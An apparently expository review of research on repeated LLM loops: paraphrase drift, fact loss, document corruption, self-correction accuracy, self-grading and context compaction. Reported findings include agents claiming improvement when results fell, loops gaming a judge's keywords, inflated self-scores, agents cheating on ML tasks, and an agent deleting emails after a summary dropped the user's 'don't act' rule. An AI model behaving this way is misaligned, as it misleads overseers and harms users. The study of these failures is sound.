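Real models don't have exactly symmetric preferences, but the falling reverse perplexity suggests that their preferences become nearly symmetric as a run goes on. The argument also fits another result from Wang and colleagues. When they gave the model the last two versions and required it to produce something different from both, it settled into a cycle of three versions, the shortest cycle that this rule allows.

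Four other tasks scored between 0.65 and 0.87. Two of them, translating between English and Chinese and switching between formal and informal style, are weaker evidence because their instructions alternate. In the translation task, every second text is in English whatever the model does, so the only informative result is that the English texts are nearly the same. Polishing scored 0.86, although its instruction allows the model to leave a good text unchanged, as GPT-5.5 often did with the abstracts in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Whether a loop ends in a cycle or a fixed point may therefore depend on the model as well as the task.

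### The same loops measured by meaning

Tacheny compared embeddings instead of characters and classified loops by the clusters their texts form. A cluster is a run of consecutive rounds in which, apart from brief exceptions, each text is similar to the one before and all lie near a common centre. A loop is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it keeps moving among a finite set of clusters, and exploratory if it never settles in any.

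Tacheny ran two loops for 50 rounds on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights, both starting from a sentence about the power of music to connect people across cultures and generations. In one loop, he told the model to make the phrasing slightly more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning. Successive versions had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and he classed the loop as contractive. With a medium cluster size, the versions formed two clusters, moving from one to the other around round 20. Around the same round, the sentences began to mention shared emotions, which were not in the original. A contractive loop can therefore add content even when the model is told to preserve the meaning.

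The other instruction was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Similarity between successive texts was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and no clusters formed. Tacheny classed this loop as exploratory and observed no oscillation in either experiment.

This can be consistent with Wang and colleagues' cycles, because two wordings of one idea are far apart in characters but close together as embeddings. A cycle that alternates between two paraphrases therefore looks like a single cluster when measured by embeddings. Tacheny's contractive run contains such a cycle, in which the phrases "bridge cultural divides" and "transcend cultural boundaries" alternate every round from round 3 to round 13.

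The negation loop also oscillates in meaning. The topic of music is gone by round 3. From round 20 to round 50, the sentences always alternate between the view that reality is subjective or chaotic and the view that it is objective or ordered. The cluster definition cannot detect this because it requires consecutive texts to be similar, and here each text contradicts the last. Comparing each sentence with the one two rounds earlier would probably have revealed the pattern. "Exploratory" seems the wrong word for this loop, since it keeps returning to the same two views for thirty rounds. Both runs used one model and one starting sentence, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

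### Tone, difficulty and length

A single property of the text may approach a common value even if the wording and meaning keep changing. Perez, Kovač and colleagues tested this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) with chains of 50 rounds, using 20 human-written texts, six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

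For each combination of model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to I / (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.2 and s is 0.6, texts that start at 0 and 1 would be at 0.2 and 0.8 after 50 rounds and at 0.32 and 0.68 after 100, approaching 0.5. A strength of 1 means that the starting value has no effect on the predicted final value.

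Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity changed little when the models rephrased, and more under the other two instructions. Attractors were generally weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing the text. An extra experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction gave confirmed this effect. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

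The results after one round often didn't predict the results of later rounds. When the models took inspiration from the previous text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one round, but by round nine Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination, but their test is easy to pass, because any slope between −1 and 1 counts. Fitting a straight line can also identify only one attractor. With both Llama models, the positivity scores split into two groups, so the fitted attractor could fall between them, where there are few texts. The broader pattern is consistent with convergence to a model's own prior, although Perez and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that language models have one.

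### Facts

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models translate English documents into another language and back, 100 times. A third model split each result into claims and checked them against the original. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after 100 round trips through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it and caused an explosion. The new version is still fluent, so a reader without the original would have little reason to suspect a problem.

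On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts about four times as fast when the text was translated through Thai as through French, though the error margins were wide. In chains that passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, with the two models assigned at random, nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds. By then 5% of the claims still matched the original, compared with 4% after 100 rounds.

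Plain rephrasing also lost facts, more steadily, and the loss had not levelled off by round 100. Temperature again affected accuracy. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held, as expected if a nearly deterministic loop had reached a cycle or fixed point early, but at temperature 1 it kept falling. After 100 rounds near zero, one article still reported that European football's governing body had fined two associations because fans booed the anthems, whereas at temperature 1 the associations had been "sanctioned" over unspecified "incidents".

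Stricter translation instructions preserved more of the facts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of social simulations with language models, treats this influence of instructions as a flaw. It describes a rerun of another telephone game, by Liu and colleagues, in which 15 agents passed on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning decayed significantly faster. The decay then did not differ significantly from that in chains told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079), but this is weak evidence that the two are equal.

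Perez and colleagues' rephrasing prompt and Mohamed and colleagues' main prompts also told the models to preserve the meaning, so their results describe rewriting under that instruction. This makes the results less useful for studying how rumours spread among people. But in a system that rewrites its own notes, the instruction is part of the update rule, so a designer needs to know its effect.

### Working documents

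Errors that would barely lower a general similarity score can make many documents useless. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced a test for such errors, called DELEGATE-52. It covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Every edit comes with an inverse. For example, one instruction is to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the next is to merge them in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so the researchers can score the result without writing a correct answer for every edit.

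A standard run has ten such round trips, or 20 edits. Each edit happens in a new session in which the model is given the current files and some irrelevant ones. A separate program for each field then compares the content with the original. In a recipe, shuffling the ingredient list doesn't affect the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers it considerably.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
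|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the exception, and 17 models preserved it almost perfectly. The versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 in the table are only 16 months apart, so models released since this test probably retain more.

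Four GPT models scored about 6 points lower on average when they could read files, write files and run code. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. With these tools, a model can change only the relevant lines and leave the rest intact, but the models often wrote out files directly instead of changing them with code. They also had to read two to five times as much text. Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools, so a better-designed agent might do better. Longer documents also lowered scores. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of 10,000.

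Scores declined smoothly on average, but individual runs often went through many round trips with almost no loss and then dropped 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These drops account for about 80% of the total loss. Better models had them later and less often, but half of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs contained at least one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice than deletions.

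### Why the loss slows down

Claude 4.6 Opus kept 94.2% of the content after one round trip and 73.1% after ten. If every round trip had preserved the same share as the first, only 55% (0.942¹⁰) would have remained after ten. The loss per round trip fell from 5.8% of the remaining score in the first to 1.6% in the last.

This could mean that the documents were approaching a fixed point, a form that further edits don't change. But the decline in the average would also slow if some documents were more fragile than others. If three quarters of them never lost anything and the rest lost 23% of their remaining content in every round trip, the average would be the same 94.2% after one round trip and 77% after ten, even though the fragile documents would still be losing content at the same rate.

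Repetition is another possible cause. Each document has only five to ten pairs of edits, so some runs start repeating them in the sixth round trip. An edit cannot remove the same detail twice, and an edit that went well once will probably go well again.

About 14% of Opus's runs had a large failure in the first round trip. Among runs that had not yet had one, the rate was 8% to 10% per round trip over the next four, and about 2% over the last three. These documents had not yet suffered a large loss, so the slowdown is not just due to having less left to lose. The rate dropped at about the time the edits began to repeat, which is weak evidence that repetition caused the slowdown. It would also drop if the fragile documents had already failed, leaving only sturdier ones.

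Longer runs are evidence against an early fixed point. Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four GPT models by repeating the same edits, and none of the scores levelled off. GPT 5.4 fell from 73% after 20 edits to 66% after 50 and 59% after 100. Over the last 50 edits, it still lost about half a percent of its remaining score per round trip.

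## Does repeated self-correction lead to better answers?

When a model revises its own answer, it may fix a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Over many rounds, accuracy tends towards the level at which fixes and new mistakes balance. If the first answers were more accurate than that, repeated revision makes them worse.

### A formula for accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the process with two rates. The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a right answer is still right after one revision. The critique score, CS, is the probability that one revision turns a wrong answer into a right one. If Acc(t) is the share of right answers after t revisions, then

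Acc(t) = CL × Acc(t−1) + CS × (1 − Acc(t−1))

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the mistakes that the model corrects. Accuracy stops changing at the level L where Acc(t) and Acc(t−1) are equal. Putting L in both places and solving gives

L = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows that the distance from L shrinks by the factor CL − CS in every round, so

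Acc(t) = L + (CL − CS)^t × (Acc(0) − L)

This is the same two-state Markov chain as for the nightly note, with "right" and "wrong" replacing the two wordings. It converges smoothly as long as CL is larger than CS, meaning a model is more likely to end up right if it was right before than if it was wrong.

Suppose CL is 0.95 and CS is 0.20. The limit is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, and the distance from it shrinks by a quarter each round.

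| Accuracy of first answers | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Both rows converge to the same value because L depends only on the two rates. In the second row, accuracy falls every round as it approaches that value. As with the note, individual answers keep changing even after accuracy settles at 0.80, because each revision makes 4% of all answers wrong and corrects another 4%.

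### Accurate models have more to lose

Revision raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, which requires

CS / (1 − CL) > Acc / (1 − Acc)

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that the more accurate a model already is, the harder it is for self-correction to help. At 75% accuracy there are three right answers for every wrong one, so to keep its accuracy from falling, the model must correct wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy the required ratio is 19, so a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it corrects every mistake.

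In an early and much-cited study, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong at first, so the model corrected at most nine and must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues had measured both rates directly in an earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), by asking eleven models each question again after they had answered it. The table shows the rates for four of these models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the value of L calculated from each model's rates.

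| Model | First accuracy | CL | CS | After one revision | Limit L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% | 84% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2% | 95.9% | 5.6% | 60.9% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 95.9% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 92.1% | 88% |

GPT-4 Turbo corrected a much larger share of its mistakes than Qwen2.5 72B did, but it still lost accuracy because it changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Qwen changed only 0.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

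The prompt affects both rates, usually in opposite directions. When it encouraged Llama 3 8B to look for errors, the model's CS on these problems rose by 3 points but its CL fell by 14. This lowered the limit from 84% to 68%, below the accuracy of the model's first answers. A prompt that stressed confidence raised CL and lowered CS.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested a single round of revision on 29 models with public weights. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, but it changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy before revision was only 17.4%, compared with 71% for the older Llama 3 8B in the table above. The way the first answers were obtained probably lowered that score, in which case part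 of the gain came from having a second chance to answer.

Results for newer models are mixed. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), tested seven models on three sets of reasoning problems. Repeated revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference for o4-mini, and lowered it for the other four, including GPT-5. The three models that avoided a loss were the ones that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Liu and Meng then told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything. The share of right answers it made wrong fell from 2% to zero, and revision raised its accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. The gain was small because the model still corrected few of its mistakes.

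### Do the two rates stay constant?

To test their formula, Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five revisions. They tested some of the 64 possible combinations of eight models and eight datasets, which covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other skills. The predicted accuracy curves were close to the actual ones. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of initial answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and accuracy converged to the same level in every case. When the prompt included "Are you sure?", accuracy on GSM8K fell towards its limit instead of rising.

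The formula assumes that the model reads only its latest answer, as in Yang and colleagues' loop. Many real loops instead append each attempt to a growing history, as *Self-Refine* does. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* compared the two designs on programming tasks, with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repairing their own programs up to ten times. Showing the full history did not help the models recover from failures, and it lowered the recovery rate on competition-level problems by 7.5 percentage points. Among runs that never recovered, about 49% produced the same wrong program for ten attempts with the history, compared with about 38% without it.

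Those repeated programs also raise a problem for the formula when the model reads only its latest answer. A single CS treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be corrected, but a model that keeps writing the same wrong program has almost no chance of correcting it, while a careless slip might disappear in the next round. As the model fixes the easy mistakes, the harder ones remain and the overall CS falls.

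For example, suppose the model has a CS of 0.50 on half of the questions and 0.02 on the other, harder half, with a CL of 0.95 and a first accuracy of 0.60 on both. The first revision gives an overall CS of 0.26, so the formula predicts that accuracy will rise to 0.84. Accuracy would actually peak at 0.71 after three rounds and then fall back to 0.60, because the model gradually changes its right answers to the hard questions into wrong ones and almost never corrects them. After five rounds, the predicted accuracy would be about 10 points too high. Yang and colleagues' test would have revealed a gap that large, but a milder mixture of questions could pass the test and still differ from the prediction after fifty rounds.

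They checked that CL and CS stay nearly constant from round to round, but report the result only for Llama 3 8B. Other evidence suggests that CL and CS aren't constant in general. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), open-ended answers improved in the first few rounds, but later revisions changed right answers to wrong ones more often. Multiple-choice answers barely changed. Reitich used rates measured on other samples of problems to predict the result of two successive revisions by different models. For pairs of linear equations, the prediction was 12 points too high with one set of rates for all problems, but less than 2 points too high with separate rates for each type of problem.

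Accuracy commonly levels off within a few rounds. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance on six tasks improved and then stabilised, usually after the first round for multiple-choice tasks. These results are the best evidence that repeated self-correction can help, and they fit the formula for models that start below their limit.

The formula also covers the case in which something outside the model knows the right answer and stops the revisions once the model finds it. CL is then 1, and

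Acc(t) = 1 − (1 − CS)^t × (1 − Acc(0))

With a CS of 0.20, an initial accuracy of 0.60 would rise to 0.96 after ten rounds and eventually approach 1. Yang and colleagues simulated this and found that accuracy rose well above the limit for unaided revision. A reliable check of whether an answer is correct is available for some tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass reliable tests, but for most questions anyone who had such a check would not need the model's answer.

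### When the text stops changing

Small revisions could mean that a model has no mistakes left to fix, or only that it has nothing new to write. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) argues for the second explanation. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, in 144 runs split evenly between arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. At each step the model read its previous answer and an instruction to improve it without adding new information. Half the runs had no outside help, and the other half included one "grounding" step in round 3, such as a calculation or a factual check.

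DeVilling measured change by the edit distance between successive answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without outside help, the average distance fell from 0.193 in rounds 1 and 2 to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. The fall was largest for Claude 3 Haiku, from 0.143 to 0.023, and smallest for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 0.265 to 0.167. In runs with a grounding step, the distance rose 28%, from 0.148 before the step to 0.190 after it.

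These numbers measure how much the text changed, not whether it improved. DeVilling reports that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly in the unaided runs, but gives no figures. Some of the decline may come from the instruction not to add new information. The effect of the grounding step is also hard to interpret, because any new text might lead to a larger rewrite, and the experiment did not test irrelevant or false text. Only 9 of the 24 unaided GPT-4o-mini runs met DeVilling's criterion for a plateau, an average distance below 0.05 over three rounds.

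DeVilling uses "non-convergence" in the paper's subtitle to mean a failure to converge on the truth, since the texts themselves were moving towards a fixed point.

### Can a model improve without new evidence?

DeVilling's explanation is that a loop without new evidence can't reduce its uncertainty. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, which compares models with people. Both answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to change it. On a multiple-choice test of mathematical reasoning, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while none of the five models' accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points. On a task of guessing the rating that went with a film review, people's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, but every model's error rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rose from 1.59, much lower than people's,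 to 2.06, slightly higher than theirs.

Tao and colleagues extended some of the loops to five passes and found almost no gain after the first revision. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern as the older models. Part of the loss on film reviews came from the prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed or disagreed with the earlier answer. A neutral prompt, which told the model to revise only if it found a specific error, reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

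They then told the models whether each multiple-choice answer was right or wrong, without revealing the right one. After a wrong answer, guessing at random among the other three options would be right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its mistakes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, so telling them an answer was wrong often didn't lead them to the right one. Most of their gain came from not changing answers that were already right.

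A model does not always seem to need new evidence to improve an answer. A person who repeats a long division may find a mistake because the problem already contains everything needed to solve it. A second attempt by a model can help in the same way, as o3-mini's gain of 3.4 points suggests. Rechecking cannot determine the exact rating someone gave a film, however, if the model has only a review that leaves the number open.

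Outside feedback is the most reliable way to improve answers. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, found that self-correction worked well on tasks with reliable external feedback, but that no earlier study had shown it working in general tasks with feedback from a prompted model. Even with feedback, later rounds can make results worse. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), agents attempted long programming tasks three times, with feedback after each attempt, and most of the improvement came in the second. On tests that check whether existing features still work, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95% in the second attempt to 90% in the third, while GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 95% to 100%.

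### When a model grades its own work

Essays and plans often have no answer key, so designers sometimes let a model score each draft and use the score to guide the next revision. This risks reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking can happen even while the weights stay fixed, though people usually discuss it in connection with training.

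The classic demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, July 2024), used 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. Both had the same written criteria, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

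The judge and the author each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same criteria. Three of them read each essay, and nobody read two versions from the same sequence. For comparison, the same model also scored each essay separately, without seeing the earlier conversation.

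With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only category in which both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the gap was smaller, and the human scores kept improving in the later rounds.

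The copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without the conversation gave scores close to the human readers', so the inflated scores can't be explained just by GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the judge and author were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one was given more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. But with only 23 essays per combination, a non-significant result doesn't show that giving the two roles different histories solves the problem.

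Xu and colleagues reported similar score inflation in 2024, based mostly on automatic comparisons with reference texts. I expect more capable models to be better judges, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests this, but studies from 2026 still find inflated scores.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator that the agent could not reach calculated sign-ups from features of the page, such as its size and the number of steps in the form. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. When the loop accepted every change the agent approved, the final version had 19% fewer sign-ups than the best earlier version.

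A stronger model judged the changes by reading the full text, the edits and its own past verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the judge could tell from the text whether the agent had succeeded, it never wrongly accepted a change. Park and Choi conclude that what a judge can see matters more than how capable it is. The study is a small pilot, and the judge had to predict the simulator's formula, which real users might not follow. Still, it shows why a designer might accept changes only when they improve results on an outside test.

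A self-correction loop can also overfit to the judge that scores it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to raise its score. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the rewritten prompt added a standard preamble full of them to every explanation. This raised the score without adding any content. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. An agent that saved such a trick in its memory could use it again in later tasks.

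Training can produce an even larger gap between how many answers a model approves and how many are right. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, training a model on its own verdicts raised its approval rate from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at 20%.

### Do models prefer their own text?

A model that prefers its own writing will score its revisions too highly from the start if it also grades them. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models can recognise their own text, and that those that recognise it better also favour it more. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of text about images. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o.

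Other recent work disagrees about the cause. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own output over other models' output, only a general preference for model-written text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge that a text is its own or someone else's can also bias the verdict in either direction.

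When a model repeatedly rewrites a person's draft and a model scores each version, a preference for model-written text in general may be as harmful as the judge's preference for its own writing. Each rewrite makes the text more like a model's, so the score can rise for that reason alone. Using a judge from another company would prevent it from favoring its own writing, but would not remove a preference that all models share.

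The bias seems to matter less when the judge answers a factual question. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to decide whether agents, some from the same model families as the judges, had cheated on machine learning tasks. GLM-5.2, from a family that was not among the agents, judged all 1,258 runs again and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% and with Claude on 93.5%. But asking the agents to assess the validity of their own experiments did not reduce cheating, which occurred in 55.6% of runs without that request and 56.3% with it.

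### How a score can rise while quality falls

A judge's score reflects both the quality of a text and features that appeal to the judge without making the text better. Suppose each proposed edit changes quality and this extra appeal by independent, normally distributed amounts, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score is quality plus extra appeal, and the loop keeps every edit that raises it.

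If the average edit neither helps nor harms, the edits that the loop keeps raise the score by 1.13 on average and quality by 0.56, so half of the apparent improvement is real. If the draft is already good and the average edit lowers its quality by 1, the kept edits still raise the score by 0.83 on average, but they lower quality by 0.08. The same judge can therefore be useful in early rounds and harmful in later ones, and the change can't be detected from its scores.

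Pan and colleagues' loop kept every new draft, so this model doesn't describe it exactly. But the author wrote each draft to satisfy the judge's feedback, which also favours changes that appeal to the judge.

A score that levels off is no better evidence of quality. It means the loop has stopped producing changes that raise the judge's score, which can happen with a poor text as easily as with a good one. In the GPT-3.5 runs, the judge's scores had levelled off by the last round, when the human readers' scores were falling.

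## What is lost when a long history is summarised again and again?

After compaction, an agent usually works from a summary of its earlier work and can't tell from that summary what is missing, whereas a model revising an answer can check it against the question again. Summaries mostly keep what the agent needs to continue its task, but more often drop the user's rules about how to do it. Few experiments follow the same items through more than three rounds of summarising, so it is still unclear whether these losses continue or level off.

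### How compaction works

Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other coding agents ask a model to summarise the history when it reaches a set size, usually 90% to 95% of the context window (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Context Compaction Theory*). A typical prompt, used in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), asked for the work done so far, the current step, the files involved, the next steps, the main technical decisions, and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

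When the summary replaces the history, the system prompt, which contains the developer's fixed instructions, stays word for word, and some agents also keep the latest messages or the files in use. New text collects after the summary until the trigger fires again. If C is the summariser and n(t) is everything added since the last compaction, then

s(t+1) = C(s(t) + n(t))

where the plus sign means joining two texts. A message from the first stretch of work therefore reaches the third summary only through the first and second.

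*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that each round of summarising removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and that summaries vary more in length and content between runs as the history gets longer. Timing also matters. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that waits until the context window is nearly full spends many steps reading outdated or wrong text, while one that compacts at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a subtask. In one such case, the summary left out four facts that the agent had already verified.

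Many agents keep the full transcript on disk, so in principle they could summarise the original history afresh each time, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would take at least 26 minutes and cost $13, and the agent would have to do this for every query.

### Why a summary cannot keep everything

Suppose two coding sessions are identical, except that in one of them the user said at the start to leave the payments folder alone. If both sessions produce the same summary, an agent that later has to tidy up the code will behave the same way in both. In *KVMEM*, Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) state more generally that if two different histories H1 and H2 have the same summary, so that C(H1) = C(H2), no model can recover the difference from the summary alone.

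If there are more possible histories than possible summaries, some different histories must share the same summary. A summary of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b histories, so it needs at least 1,000 bits to preserve the answers to 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions without error.

Tirmazi and colleagues turn this into an exact result by comparing compaction to a standard problem in computer science. Alice knows the history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question that Alice has not seen and must answer it without asking her anything. The length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a chosen level is called the one-way communication complexity of the problem. Their main theorem is that the smallest possible summary for a given set of questions and a given error has exactly this length. The proof is short because the summariser does Alice's job and the model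 that later reads the summary does Bob's, so any method for one problem also works for the other.

The theorem is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the answer for many kinds of question. Suppose an agent lists the software packages a project uses, and the user may later ask whether any package on another list is among them. A summary that can answer every such question correctly must determine the whole set. For 1,000 packages out of a possible million, that takes about 10,000 bits, so the summary can't be much shorter than the list.

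The result covers a single compaction. It assumes that the summariser doesn't know the question in advance and that whoever chooses the question hasn't seen the summary. It concerns only information, so it doesn't guarantee that a language model could write the shortest adequate summary. Its lower limits still apply to later rounds, because a summary of a summary can't restore what the first one lost unless the agent rereads the missing information elsewhere. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how quickly errors grow with the number of rounds.

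Real summarisers can fall far short of the theoretical limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a given item was among them. Answers based on the resulting summary were about as accurate as random guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records a set but gives some false positives, made far fewer errors at the same size. Few users need a prose summary to hold 15,000 items, but knowing the type of question in advance was not enough for the service to keep the information needed to answer it.

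### Which instructions disappear

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) scattered 20 project constraints through an 88-turn conversation, mentioning each once. All of them differed from the usual choice: the retry limit was seven instead of three, for example, and the client had vetoed a popular caching tool. A model summarised the conversation repeatedly, with more work between rounds. On average over five runs, 91% of the constraints survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third. Where a constraint was lost, the model used the usual default without expressing any uncertainty.

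The total compression also rose, from 9-fold to 17-fold and then 31-fold, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more rounds from that of a tighter summary. The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In another of Zahn and Chana's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 40% of questions about 2,000 drug facts after 37-fold compression, but none in a replication with milder compression, between 5-fold and 20-fold.

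Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions, in which a model identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a judge from another model family. The losses were very uneven:

| Type of constraint | Share lost in one compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review | 35.9% |
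| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Rules of the last two types were about six times as likely to disappear as descriptions of the product. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser focuses on what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports much lower retention, at most 28.6% on one set of coding tasks. Salle and colleagues point out that this study mostly used models with public weights and smaller context windows. In an example from the paper, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until instructed. The agent complied at first, but the summary dropped this condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

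Salle and colleagues tracked rules over many rounds of summarisation using ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The task forbids copying the original, using the internet and submitting work that isn't original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, since those that summarised most often also dropped the most rules. Averaged over all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.51.

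### Decay or plateau?

Suppose the first summary of a history keeps 80% of its items. How many survive later rounds depends on whether some items are more fragile than others, as with the documents in Laban and colleagues' test. If every item has an 80% chance of surviving each round, about 11% (0.8¹⁰) will be left after ten rounds. If 70% of the items always survive and each of the rest has a one-in-three chance of surviving each round, the first round also keeps 80% (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3), but about 70% will be left after ten.

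| Items left after | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally fragile | 80% | 64% | 51% | 11% |
| Seven in ten always survive | 80% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

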